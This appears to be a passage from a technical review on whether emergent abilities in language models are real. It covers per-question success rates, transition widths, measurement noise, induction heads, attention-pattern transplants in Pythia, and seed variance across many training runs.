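Questions that require a written answer have no listed options to compare. Researchers can instead sample many answers to each question from the same model and use the success rate as a continuous score. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed these success rates for Pythia models on 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark.

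Models' success rates on individual problems formed a continuous spread with a long tail of very small values. If a model either knew how to solve a problem or didn't, the rates would cluster near 0 and 1. Most of the distributions had a low maximum, such as 0.01 or 0.1.

The shape of this tail explains how average performance improves with repeated attempts. If the success rate on a problem is p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. But when the researchers averaged pass@k over all the problems, minus the logarithm of the average fell only as a power law, k^−b. They prove that the power law arises when the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only then. The share of problems with success rates below p is then proportional to p^b. With b = 0.3, for example, about half of the problems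 with success rates below 1% have rates below 0.1%.

A broad spread of small success rates fits wide transitions better than narrow ones. If success rates follow logistic curves and the switching points are spread evenly over a thousandfold range of compute, about 36% of problems will have success rates between 0.1% and 10% when the transition width is 10, but only about 4% when it is 1.26. But so few of the Pythia success rates are above 10% that the data covers mostly the beginning of the transitions and can't rule out a steep rise later.

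A small success rate could also come from lucky guesses. A model that guesses a random whole number from 1 to 100 will solve 1% of the problems whose answers lie in that range, even if it has learned nothing about how to solve them. If guessing explains the success rate, the rate may stay level over a wide range of compute and then jump when the model learns the method.

Guessing is a less likely explanation for a result in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), which tested models on arithmetic with different numbers of digits. On three-digit addition in base 7, a small reasoning model called R1-1.5B solved 8% of the problems on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. Blind guessing would rarely succeed because there are several hundred possible sums. If the model could always solve 8% of the problems and never solve the rest, it would still have solved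 only 8% after 32 attempts. If it had an 8% chance on every problem, it would have solved about 93%, which is close to the actual figure. For a given average success rate, the share solved within 32 attempts is highest when every problem has an equal chance, so the model must have had some chance on nearly all of them.

The same model failed every attempt at base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, so partial success on addition doesn't mean that success rates rise slowly on every task. However, a model that solves a problem several per cent of the time could still fail it 32 times in a row.

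Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, sampled far more answers. They tested Pythia checkpoints spanning about five orders of magnitude of training compute on 128 problems from MATH and 128 from GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They estimated pass@k for k up to 10,000, which requires at least 10,000 answers per problem. The best checkpoints solved nearly every GSM8K problem at least once within 10,000 attempts, although Du and colleagues had found that Pythia never got above chance on this benchmark. Many MATH problems remained unsolved.

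With this many attempts, however, a model could get the right answer by guessing. A guess that is right once in 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed within 10,000. The GSM8K result therefore shows that the success rates were above zero, but not that the models had partly learned to solve the problems. Researchers could test for partial learning by checking the working in the successful answers, or by seeing whether the success rate on each problem rises steadily from one checkpoint to the next. The study fits its curves to averages over the 128 problems, so it gives no transition widths for single problems.

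Unlike a single token, a written answer can also be reached in many ways. A model's success rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the solutions that end in the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that there are probably exponentially many such solutions, and that it's unclear why the probability of one reference solution predicts success so well. A jump on one token may therefore affect only some of the ways to solve a problem. If a model already succeeds 20% of the time by repeated addition and then suddenly learns to multiply, its success rate will rise from 20%, not from zero.

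### Partial success in frontier models

Pythia models are weak at mathematics by current standards, so partial success might be typical only of models working near the limit of their abilities. But McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found something similar in much stronger models. The study, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. It also used earlier results from ten models on 71 hacking challenges.

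Each model attempted each task five times under each set of feedback rules. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two independent attempts succeeded. They measured reliability as the share of attempts at those tasks that succeeded. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and they were more reliable on all but HealthBench, a test of medical conversations.

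Many tasks must pass through a period of partial success. If every task went directly from never solved to always solved between two model generations, reliability would be 100% on every task a model could solve at all, and it couldn't improve. The result doesn't show how much training compute this period spans, because successive releases also differ in data and training methods.

Five attempts is also a small sample. A task with a true success rate of 30% has a 47% chance of counting as within reach, so the list of newly reachable tasks includes some that crossed the threshold by luck. The researchers measured reliability only on tasks within reach, which excludes many with low success rates.

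Their main subject, the limit on how much computation a model may use while answering, adds another threshold. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt increased success by about 12 percentage points on average, though this was measured on only 12 problems. Suppose one model needs 1.2 million tokens to solve a problem and its successor needs 0.9 million. With a limit of 1 million, success on that problem jumps from 0 to 100%, although the number of tokens needed has fallen by only a quarter.

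### How steep are single questions?

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, can estimate the steepness of each question. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that the theory gives every model an ability and every question a difficulty and a discrimination. Discrimination is the question's steepness, the rate at which the chance of a correct answer increases with ability.

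Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, applied this method to 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks, using 6,612 checkpoints of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They model the expected score on a question as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d · (θ − z)))

where θ is the model's ability, z the question's difficulty and d its discrimination. They also found that ability increases roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, θ = a · ln C + b. Substituting this into the first formula gives a logistic curve in compute for every question, with

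transition width = 81^(1/(a·d))

The width is 81 if a·d is 1, 9 if it is 2, and 3 if it is 4. Doubling a question's discrimination reduces its width to the square root of the original width.

The values that Truong and colleagues discuss describe how much discrimination varies between questions, not how large it typically is. Its standard deviation was 0.61 on ARC Challenge and 0.14 on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. These figures can't be converted into widths without typical values of a and d. They do suggest that the questions on ARC Challenge differ considerably in steepness, so a single width would describe that benchmark poorly.

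The fitted slopes may also be a poor measure of how abruptly success on a question changes. A logistic fit can merge two separate jumps into one gradual rise, as a sigmoid fit can for tokens. Fitting one curve to many training runs can hide jumps that occur at a different level of ability in each run.

The choice of score has a similar effect. Truong and colleagues prefer a score based on the probability of the correct answer's text, adjusted for its length in characters. If they divide the log-probability by the number of characters, as is common, a hundredfold rise in the probability of a 20-character answer, from 0.001 to 0.1, raises the adjusted score only from 0.71 to 0.89. The score also leaves out the wrong options, which help determine whether the model's answer is marked correct.

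No study published by early October 2026 appears to have measured the transition widths of individual benchmark questions directly. The nearest approach is a curve in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which relates the average score on a group of questions to model size n:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α · (ln n − β)))

Here c is the score from guessing, β sets the curve's position, and α sets its steepness. The width in model size is 81^(1/α). But the curve describes the average over a subtask, so this width could be far larger than the width for a typical question.

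### Noise that looks like a jump

A published per-item curve often has only one mark, right or wrong, for each model. With so little data, a question can seem to show a sharp transition even when the chance of a correct answer is the same for every model. Suppose four models of increasing size each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. There is a 19% chance that their marks will form a clean jump, with one or more failures followed only by successes. On a benchmark with 1,000 such questions, about 190 would seem to show emergent abilities.

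*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes the noise due to sampling different answers to the same question from the noise due to choosing a finite set of questions. Adding questions reduces the noise in a benchmark's average, but measuring one particular question more precisely requires sampling more answers to it. If two models both have a true success rate of 50% on a question and each answers it 20 times, the chance that the measured rate rises from at most 10% for the first model to at least 90% for the second is about one in 25 million.

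Always taking the model's most probable answer makes the score on a question repeatable, but the score can still depend on how the prompt is worded. Suppose the log-probability of the right option is on average 0.2 below that of the best wrong option in one model and 0.1 above it in the next. If rewording the prompt can shift this difference by 0.5 in either direction, some wordings will show a jump from wrong to right, some will show no change and others may show the reverse. Using the same prompt for every model doesn't solve the problem, because its wording may happen to suit one of them. Testing each model with many equivalent wordings would show that the average difference had risen by only 0.3.

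Small differences in training can also change the marks. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) compared two copies of BERT-Base, an early language model, that differed only in the random seed for their final stage of training. Their overall accuracy differed by 0.1 percentage points, but they gave different answers to 8% of the questions. Someone who mistook one copy for a larger model would have seen about 4% of the questions as newly learned and about 4% as forgotten. To reduce this noise, the study averaged each question's marks over many training runs before comparing model sizes.

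Some answers also change from right to wrong, and others from wrong to right, when a model continues training. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found that the models that changed most lost 9% to 16% of the true-or-false answers they had originally got right, while their average scores stayed level or rose. Models that gained more right answers also tended to lose more. On the study's fitted line, an acquisition rate of 10% corresponds to a forgetting rate of 8.5%. Some of this may be real learning and forgetting, but the same pattern would appear if models were nearly tied between true and false on many questions and any further training pushed them one way or the other. Testing several later checkpoints would help separate the two explanations, because an answer the model has really learned should usually stay right.

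Repeated tests of one training run can't rule out luck in the run itself. A graph with a single run at each size tends to show the most common outcome, and Zhao and colleagues found that this outcome can jump even when the average over many runs rises smoothly. Measuring the width of an item's transition convincingly would therefore require closely spaced sizes, several runs at each size, and many samples and several prompts at each checkpoint.

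Some of the data needed to answer this for multiple-choice questions already exists. Truong and colleagues used checkpoints from models of 14 sizes, with neighbouring sizes differing by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and each run has 6 to 30 checkpoints. The runs also cover 25 mixtures of training data, so researchers could check whether performance on a question jumps at a similar point across mixtures. Fitting each question separately, with the wrong options included, would show which transitions are wide and which are too narrow to measure at this spacing.

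## Do jumps on items coincide with sudden changes inside the model?

Scoring a model's answers doesn't change its weights. If an item's score jumps because a new mechanism forms inside the network during a short stretch of training, the scoring rule can't fully explain the jump. To show this, researchers have to find a mechanism that appears at the same time as the jump, and show that it causes the jump by removing it from a model that has it or adding it to one that doesn't.

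### A stricter meaning of emergence

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell reserve the word "emergence" for cases where a system has reorganised itself so that a shorter description predicts its behaviour. They think the shape of a performance curve is the wrong evidence for this. Fluid dynamics, for example, uses bulk quantities such as pressure to predict how water flows, without following any molecule. The equivalent for a language model would be a mechanism whose short description predicts the model's answers without a list of its weights.

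By this standard, a jump can occur without emergence. A program may fail until its last component is added and then work perfectly, but Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell don't count that sudden improvement as emergent.

Berti and colleagues apply the standard by asking whether a simple circuit in the network tracks the ability, whether intervening on that circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit is enough to predict the behaviour without the rest of the weights. They say that researchers have begun to supply such evidence for a handful of abilities, and that most of the 137 on Wei and colleagues' list remain untested.

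A mechanism could pass all three tests even if it formed slowly, and there might be no mechanism that anyone can describe behind a very abrupt jump. Evidence from inside the network therefore helps show whether a transition is sharp only if it includes the timing of the internal change.

### Induction heads and syntax heads

Transformers move information between tokens through components called attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights, called its attention pattern, to that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to 1, and the head mixes information from the tokens in proportion to them. A head may spread the weight evenly or concentrate it on a single token.

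Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". A head in an earlier layer records, for each token, which token came just before it, so the induction head can find the token that followed the previous "Mrs" and copy it. The researchers identified induction heads by giving models random sequences that repeated and measuring how strongly each head attended to the earlier copy of the token due next.

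They compared the formation of induction heads with in-context learning, meaning how much a model benefits from earlier text. They measured this as the loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 within one doubling of training, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed level. A difference of 0.4 makes the correct token typically 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the average loss.

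The same mechanism suddenly improved the model's predictions of some tokens and worsened its predictions of others. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the loss on the last token of "The Dursleys" dropped during the window because the name had already appeared. The loss on the first "Potter" after "Mrs" rose because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues ran two tests of whether induction heads cause in-context learning. First, they changed the architecture so that each head could combine information about a token with information about the previous one. Induction heads normally depend on a head in an earlier layer for this. With the change, one-layer models, which normally develop little in-context learning, developed much more, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. Second, they removed individual heads from trained models. In small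 attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

The evidence for large models is weaker, because Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for each and did not remove any heads. They also suggest another explanation, that models learn at this point how to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. Later models do have induction heads. In Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 3% of heads had a matching score of at least 0.3, and some reached 0.98. But finding the heads in a finished model does not show how suddenly they formed.

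The other early case concerns grammar. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They found that the loss fell abruptly during training when particular heads began to follow the grammatical structure of sentences. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who reject most claims of emergence in language models, call this a candidate for real emergence because the new structure seems to allow a simpler description of what the network does.

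### Copying attention from a later checkpoint

Induction heads affect a large share of all tokens, which is why they show up in the average loss. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same kind of change behind single test items. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and ten training runs of each size. Each task consisted of one prompt with one correct next token:

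- copying a string, as in "1 … 9 1 … 8", where the next token should be 9
- completing a word that appeared earlier in the prompt, such as "attention" after "atten"
- continuing a numbered list
- naming the right person in a sentence about two people, such as Mary rather than John

For each run, the researchers looked for the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the most probable one. Whether a token ranks first can only change abruptly, so they also plotted the correct token's probability. It stayed very small until the checkpoint before the switch and then rose steeply. The switch happened at different steps in runs of the same size, and some of the smaller models never learned the task.

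They then compared the attention patterns at the checkpoints just before and after the jump. In the copying task, two heads had gone from nearly uniform attention to clear patterns, with one attending to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied. In the task with two names, a head that had put much of its attention weight on John moved most of it to Mary.

To test whether these changes caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues transplanted attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. A head's output is the product S·V, where S holds the attention weights and V holds the information available from each token. They ran the later model on the prompt, recorded a head's weights S′, and made the same head in the earlier model compute S′·V, leaving everything else unchanged. They did this for one head at a time and ranked the heads by how much the probability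 of the correct token rose, excluding heads that had merely moved attention to the first token of the prompt, which many heads do by default. Transplanting the patterns of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the difference in probability, and transplanting fewer had a weaker effect.

This is better evidence than a coincidence in timing. It also shows that the earlier model's V and all its later layers could already produce the right answer once the model attended to the right tokens. The jump therefore came from completing a mechanism whose other parts were in place, like the program that fails until its last component is added.

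The transplant is a less demanding test when the answer is in the prompt, as in copying, because the later model's attention pattern already locates the answer and the earlier model only has to copy it. Continuing a numbered list is a better test, since the next number usually hasn't appeared yet, and the transplant worked there too. The choice of heads is a smaller concern. The researchers picked the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt, so the transplant may generally need somewhat more heads, but attention would still be what the earlier model lacked.

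### How short was the jump?

The spacing of the Pythia checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can measure the width of these jumps. After step 1,000, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens of training. If a Pythia model formed its induction heads in the same window as the models of Olsson and colleagues, only the checkpoint at step 2,000 would fall inside it. We therefore couldn't distinguish a change that took ten steps from one that took a thousand.

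This matters more for jumps early in training. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the amount of training doubles, so a rise between those checkpoints could have a transition width of nearly 2. Between steps 100,000 and 101,000, it grows by only 1%, so a complete rise there would have a width of at most 1.01, which is narrow.

Whether a jump looks sudden also depends on which score is plotted. Baherwani and colleagues say that capabilities arise sharply even on a continuous measure, but their measure is probability, which can look flat while log-probability rises steadily. Plotting log-probability for the same checkpoints would show whether the model was already improving during the flat stretch before a jump.

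The models are also small and the tasks simple, as the researchers acknowledge. All four tasks require the model to find one or two particular tokens in a short prompt. A chemistry question might depend on attention in a less obvious way, or on facts stored in other layers.

### One row at a time

No one knows the correct attention pattern for an ordinary English sentence, so Baherwani and colleagues built tasks where it is known. In the linear-map task, a small transformer reads 16 random bits and has to output another 16, each the parity of three particular input bits. The model has to learn which three input bits determine each output bit. A 16-by-16 grid of zeros and ones records the correct answer, with a row for each output bit and a 1 for each of its three input bits.

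The total loss stayed level for long stretches and fell in sudden drops. When the researchers plotted the loss for each output bit separately, they found that every drop came from the model learning one row. The loss on a row is ln 2, or about 0.69, when the model is guessing the bit, and almost zero once it has fully learned the row. There are only 16 rows, so each drop removes a sixteenth of the reducible loss and is visible in the total. In one case they examined closely, two heads spread their attention roughly evenly at step 2,500. By step 3,000, the two heads together had concentrated their attention on the three bits for that row.

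They also added a bonus to every head's attention scores for the correct bits. The model then learned all the rows almost at once, without plateaus. The effect was largest on a harder version with eight relevant bits per row, where an ordinary transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while one with the bonus finished in under 1,000. The network can easily work out a parity once it reads the right bits, so the plateau is the time it takes to find them.

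Parity exaggerates the effect, as it did in Michaud and colleagues' experiment, because it is all-or-nothing. A second task avoids this problem. The model sees a row of coloured cells change repeatedly according to a rule that sets each cell's next colour based on three neighbouring cells, and knowing two of the three already narrows down the answer. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. With longer rows, the same rule produced a longer plateau and then a more abrupt drop. With 512 cells, no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers again nudged attention towards the right cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length.

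Progress on an item can therefore change from gradual to abrupt just because the relevant tokens are harder to find, even if the item tests the same skill. MLP-Mixer, which mixes positions with fixed learned weights instead of attention, learned the linear map about ten times faster than a transformer, though it did worse on the coloured cells. Sharpness thus depends partly on how transformers search for the relevant tokens, and the width of a benchmark item's transition depends on the models being tested.

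### Splitting a token's loss by direction

In the linear-map task, each item depends on a single change inside the model. Most tokens in ordinary text depend on several, so their loss may fall smoothly even if each change is sudden. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method called POLCA to separate these changes.

The method treats a network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Training moves the point. Between two nearby checkpoints, movement along a direction b changes the loss on token x by approximately

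(slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance moved along b)

plus a correction for curvature. Adding up these changes over training gives a separate curve for every token and direction. The slope differs between tokens, so the same movement can lower the loss on one and raise it on another.

Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions along which the average loss had the highest curvature. They found a new direction at regular intervals during training, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and dropped those that raised the average loss overall. For each remaining direction, they then grouped tokens whose curves had similar shapes.

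They first tried this on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Each sum has four output digits, and the loss curves differ visibly by digit position, so grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves recovered the positions. This grouping did not recover carrying, the step in which a 1 passes to the next column, but POLCA did. The table below shows the group with the largest share of carries, and the share of groups with what the researchers call a hidden breakthrough.

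| Curves used for grouping | Largest share of carries in a group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| POLCA, random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA, high-curvature directions | 97% | 36% |

With random numbers, nearly half of all tens and hundreds digits involve a carry, so a share of 51% means that ordinary loss curves hardly separate carries from non-carries. Even random directions reach 90%, which suggests that this distinction is present across much of the weight space. But the hidden breakthroughs nearly disappear with random directions, so they depend heavily on which directions the researchers choose.

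The definition of a hidden breakthrough also has little to do with steepness. For each curve, the researchers find the point where its rate of change shifts most, and they count the breakthrough as hidden if this happens on average after step 1,000, when the total loss has levelled off. Even a gentle curve has such a point. The 36% therefore shows that many groups of tokens keep changing along some direction after the total loss levels off, but it doesn't measure how quickly they change.

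### Sharp parts in a smooth curve

Kangaslahti and colleagues repeated the analysis on a 40-million-parameter model they trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the curve for one group tended to rise when the curve for a second group fell. One of these two groups contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital", and the other contained similar-looking phrases with a different role, such as items in a list. The curves along single directions often changed suddenly, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly.

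This is how Michaud and colleagues' polygenic tokens would behave, because the loss on a token is a sum over all directions.

However, a breakthrough along one direction may also result from the choice of axes. Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and the loss on a token is 2 − x − y. Training first raises x from 0 to 1 over 100 steps, then raises y from 0 to 1 over the next 100, so the loss falls steadily by 0.01 per step. Along the y axis, there is no improvement for 100 steps and then it suddenly begins, which POLCA would register as a hidden breakthrough. If we describe the same training run with the axes rotated by 45 degrees, all the improvement lies along the diagonal between x and y, where it is steady, and the other axis contributes nothing.

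Kangaslahti and colleagues accept that the best choice of directions is an open question. They argue that a direction is meaningful because the tokens it groups together share a skill, and their evidence for this is good in the case of carrying. A transplant like the one in the Pythia experiments would be stronger evidence. If someone moved an early checkpoint along only the carrying direction, and the model began to carry correctly but kept making its other errors, that would show that the direction corresponds to a mechanism. Without such a test, their conclusion that a model either knows a concept or doesn't, "with little middle ground", is stronger than the curves support.

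### Progress during the plateau

Other researchers have looked inside networks during a plateau and found steady change. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks to compute the parity of a few bits hidden among many. The error stayed at chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly. They showed that training gradually strengthens the network's response to the relevant bits throughout the plateau, so it is not a blind search that eventually succeeds. This progress does not show up in the loss or the error rate.

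*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap round like the hours on a clock. The transformer showed grokking, a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has learned its training examples. The researchers worked out that the network treats numbers as rotations, which let them measure how much of this method the weights contained at each training step. The method built up gradually alongside memorised answers, and performance on new sums improved sharply only towards the end, as training removed those answers.

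Baherwani and colleagues note that grokking differs from the jumps in their own experiments, where the training loss itself drops. The parity result is closer to their linear-map task, but it fits poorly with their suggestion that each head searches separately for the right pattern, which would explain why models with more heads learn faster. If the search is blind, a model halfway through a plateau is no nearer to the solution than at the start, whereas if training steadily strengthens the right connections, the model is halfway there. An experimenter could test this by resuming training several times from a checkpoint in the middle of a plateau, with the data in a different order each time. Under a blind search, the time remaining until the jump would vary as widely across these runs as the total time does across runs started from the beginning.

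A small calculation shows how steady progress could still produce an abrupt change in attention. Suppose a head has to single out one token among n, and starts by giving each a weight of 1/n. Let a be the weight on the right token. Training raises that token's attention score at a rate proportional to how much a small increase would change the head's output, which is a(1 − a). The weight depends on the score through a logistic curve, so it grows at the rate

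da/dt = a²(1 − a)²

in suitable units of time. With 100 tokens, the weight takes 95 units to go from 1% to 10%, and then only 27 to go from 10% to 90%. Halfway through the first stage, it has almost doubled, to 1.9%, which nobody would notice on a graph. With 1,000 tokens, the first stage takes 1,000 units and the second still takes 27. The transition width in training time falls from 1.28 to 1.03.

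This simple model leaves out most of what happens in a real network, but it reproduces the pattern that Baherwani and colleagues found with the coloured cells, where longer rows brought longer plateaus and more abrupt drops. In the model, the score rises continuously, and no new process begins when the plateau ends. An attention pattern can therefore hide gradual change, much as an exact-match score does, so a sudden change in the pattern doesn't prove that the weights changed suddenly.

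### Components and items

The evidence of sharp change is strongest for attention patterns and for items for which the model lacks only one or two of these patterns. Induction heads formed within a doubling of training. In the Pythia tasks, the probability of the right answer rose between neighbouring checkpoints, and the transplants link that rise to attention. The weights themselves may well change gradually. On items that depend on many components, the jumps can combine into a smooth curve, as they seem to on the Wikipedia tokens.

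Similar items don't necessarily jump together, even when they share a component. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model learned to copy different strings at different training steps, so they built each task from a single prompt. They suspect that a model has one circuit for copying and others for deciding when to copy, and that it learns the deciding circuits at different rates for different strings.

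To check this, they compared the 16 most influential heads for different strings in the largest model. On average, two strings shared six of these heads, compared with one or two expected by chance. The number shared ranged from two to ten, depending on the training run. So the strings rely partly on the same heads, but knowing that the model now has a copying head would not let us predict which strings it can copy.

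That falls short of Berti and colleagues' third test, which requires the circuit to make the other weights irrelevant. Because similar strings switch at different steps, a benchmark average could look smooth even if all its questions test the same skill and the model learns each one abruptly.

No one has yet shown which case applies to an ordinary benchmark question. Researchers could find out by running the transplant on questions from a real test, using closely spaced checkpoints. If a few attention patterns from a slightly later checkpoint turned a wrong answer into a confident right one, the question would be like the copying task. If each transplant raised the probability of the right answer a little, and no small set of heads accounted for most of the gain, the question's score would have many causes and would probably climb gradually.

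## Is the timing of a jump set by model size or by chance?

In most graphs of score against model size, each point comes from a single training run. If a model with 1 billion parameters fails a task and one with 3 billion passes it, the task may need the larger size, or the smaller model may have had an unlucky start. Separating these explanations requires repeated runs at the same size, which are expensive. The original Pythia suite has one run at each of its ten sizes. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more runs at five of those sizes, but did not go above 410 million parameters because of computing costs.

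### Two hundred runs at every size

Zhao and colleagues used models small enough to train in a few hours. In their main task, a transformer adds two numbers and writes the sum from last digit to first, with markers to help it line up the digits. It trains on numbers of up to 35 digits and is tested on 40-digit numbers. They varied width (1 to 12 attention heads per layer, in six-layer models) separately from depth (1 to 12 layers, with eight heads per layer). At each size, they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed. They trained every model until it had learned the task at the training lengths, so a failure at 40 digits means the model's method doesn't extend to longer numbers.

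The smallest models all failed. At intermediate sizes, runs clustered at either near-zero or high accuracy, with few in between. The most common score jumped at a certain size. The mean score, the share of runs above 20% accuracy, and the average score of those runs rose more evenly, except from two layers to three, where they jumped too.

The most common score across runs jumps because it behaves like a majority vote. A small rise in the share of successful runs, from 45% to 55%, switches the most common outcome from failure to success.

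### What single runs would show

Suppose that the chance of success is 10% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 90% for a large one. Failed runs score 0%, and successful runs score 40%, 65% and 90% at the three sizes. A laboratory that trains one model of each size will get one of these graphs:

| Scores at the three sizes | What the graph seems to show | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 90 | A jump at the large size | 40.5% |
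| 0, 65, 90 | A jump at the medium size | 40.5% |
| 40, 65, 90 | Steady improvement | 4.5% |
| 0, 0, 0 | No ability at any size | 4.5% |
| 40, 0, 90 | A dip, then recovery | 4.5% |
| 0, 65, 0 | An ability that appears and vanishes | 4.5% |
| 40, 0, 0 or 40, 65, 0 | An ability that large models lose | 1% |

Four in five laboratories would report a jump, even though the odds of success rise in equal steps. If two laboratories ran the same experiment, both would report a jump, but at different model sizes, about a third of the time. A few repeats don't help much, because with ten runs per size, the measured share of successes at the medium size still has a standard error of 16 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for 200 runs.

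Zhao and colleagues drew such graphs from real runs on a second task, in which the model writes out every number between two given ones. They had 250 runs at each size and connected the runs that shared a seed number. From the 250 resulting curves, they picked the one with the highest breakthroughness, which jumps abruptly, and the one with the highest linearity, which is almost straight. As they say in a footnote, the same seed produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes, so each curve is one random draw per size, like a row of the table.

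Chance can also produce a dip. When the researchers widened the models in the counting task, the mean score fell before it rose. The mean among successful runs improved throughout, so the dip occurred because a smaller share of runs succeeded. Wei's examples of tasks where performance worsens before it improves might have a similar cause, though nobody has trained enough large models to check.

In a plain-language summary for the ICML 2026 conference, Zhao and colleagues write that "the switch isn't really sudden at all", but their paper calls the discontinuities real. The summary refers to the chance of success, which changes gradually with model size, while the paper refers to individual models, each of which has either learned the skill or not. The histograms compare finished models, so they don't show how quickly a successful run learned the skill.

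### Clusters on a continuous score

Exact match could create two clusters by itself, because it gives no partial credit. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the runs by loss. For each test sum they took the loss on the token that the model predicted worst, then averaged over all the sums in the test set X:

error = (1/|X|) · Σ (largest token loss in the answer to x)

This score uses the worst token because errors are rare and an average over the whole answer would hide them. It is the largest of several continuous quantities, so it is also continuous, and a small change in a model's probabilities can't make it jump. The two clusters remained under this score.

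A continuous score can still create false clusters if it compresses differences at both extremes. Suppose that the log-odds of a correct token follow one bell curve across runs, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3. After conversion to probabilities, 46% of the runs lie below 0.1 or above 0.9 and only 11% lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so there appear to be two kinds of run. Loss is less likely to mislead in this way because it compresses differences only among the good runs. The same runs would form a single peak near zero loss with a long tail, so two separate peaks in the loss are good evidence of two kinds of run. The losses of the addition models clearly form two such peaks. In the counting task, the failed runs are more spread out in loss, so the evidence is weaker.

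So Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about scoring rules doesn't explain these clusters, though it may still explain part of any particular graph.

### The smallest size that can succeed

Zhao and colleagues distinguish the size at which some runs start to succeed, which they call the minimum capacity for the task, from the larger size at which most runs do. In the addition task, the minimum capacity is three layers in the models of varying depth and two heads in the models of varying width. A cluster of highly successful runs appeared as soon as models reached this minimum, rather than the best of the failed runs gradually improving until they separated from the rest.

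Between these two sizes, a single run will usually fail at something the network can learn. A graph with one run per size therefore tends to show the threshold at too large a size. In the worked example, nine in ten laboratories would conclude that the small model can't do the task.

A minimum measured this way depends partly on the number of runs. If the true chance of success is 1.5%, a set of 200 runs will contain no successes about one time in 20, so what looks like a hard limit could be a low probability. The counting task gives better evidence of a real limit, because one-layer models of every width tried failed on sequences longer than those in training, even though they were almost perfect at the trained lengths.

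Two networks at the minimum size for addition can have very different parameter counts. One with three layers of eight heads has about eight times as many parameters, excluding embeddings, as one with six layers of two heads. "Model size" on the axis of an emergence graph combines width and depth, and a task may depend on one more than the other.

### Eighty resets of Qwen

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated it by resetting the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, to random weights. They then trained the whole network further on mixtures of news text and practice questions for MMLU, the multiple-choice exam benchmark, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

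| Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | Accuracy across the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% for most runs |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | Around 25% or above for all runs |

The clusters at 10% also appeared in the log-likelihood. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest single-peaked distribution, gave p < 0.001. Training loss had only one peak across the same kind of run, so the split doesn't just reflect some runs training badly in general.

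However, 25% is only chance level on MMLU. Models in the lower cluster don't answer in the required format, while those in the upper cluster do, and some of these have also recovered a little knowledge. The result therefore shows a jump in learning the answer format, which is one of the shared prerequisites that can make a whole benchmark jump at once. It doesn't show that models acquire knowledge of law or medicine in a jump.

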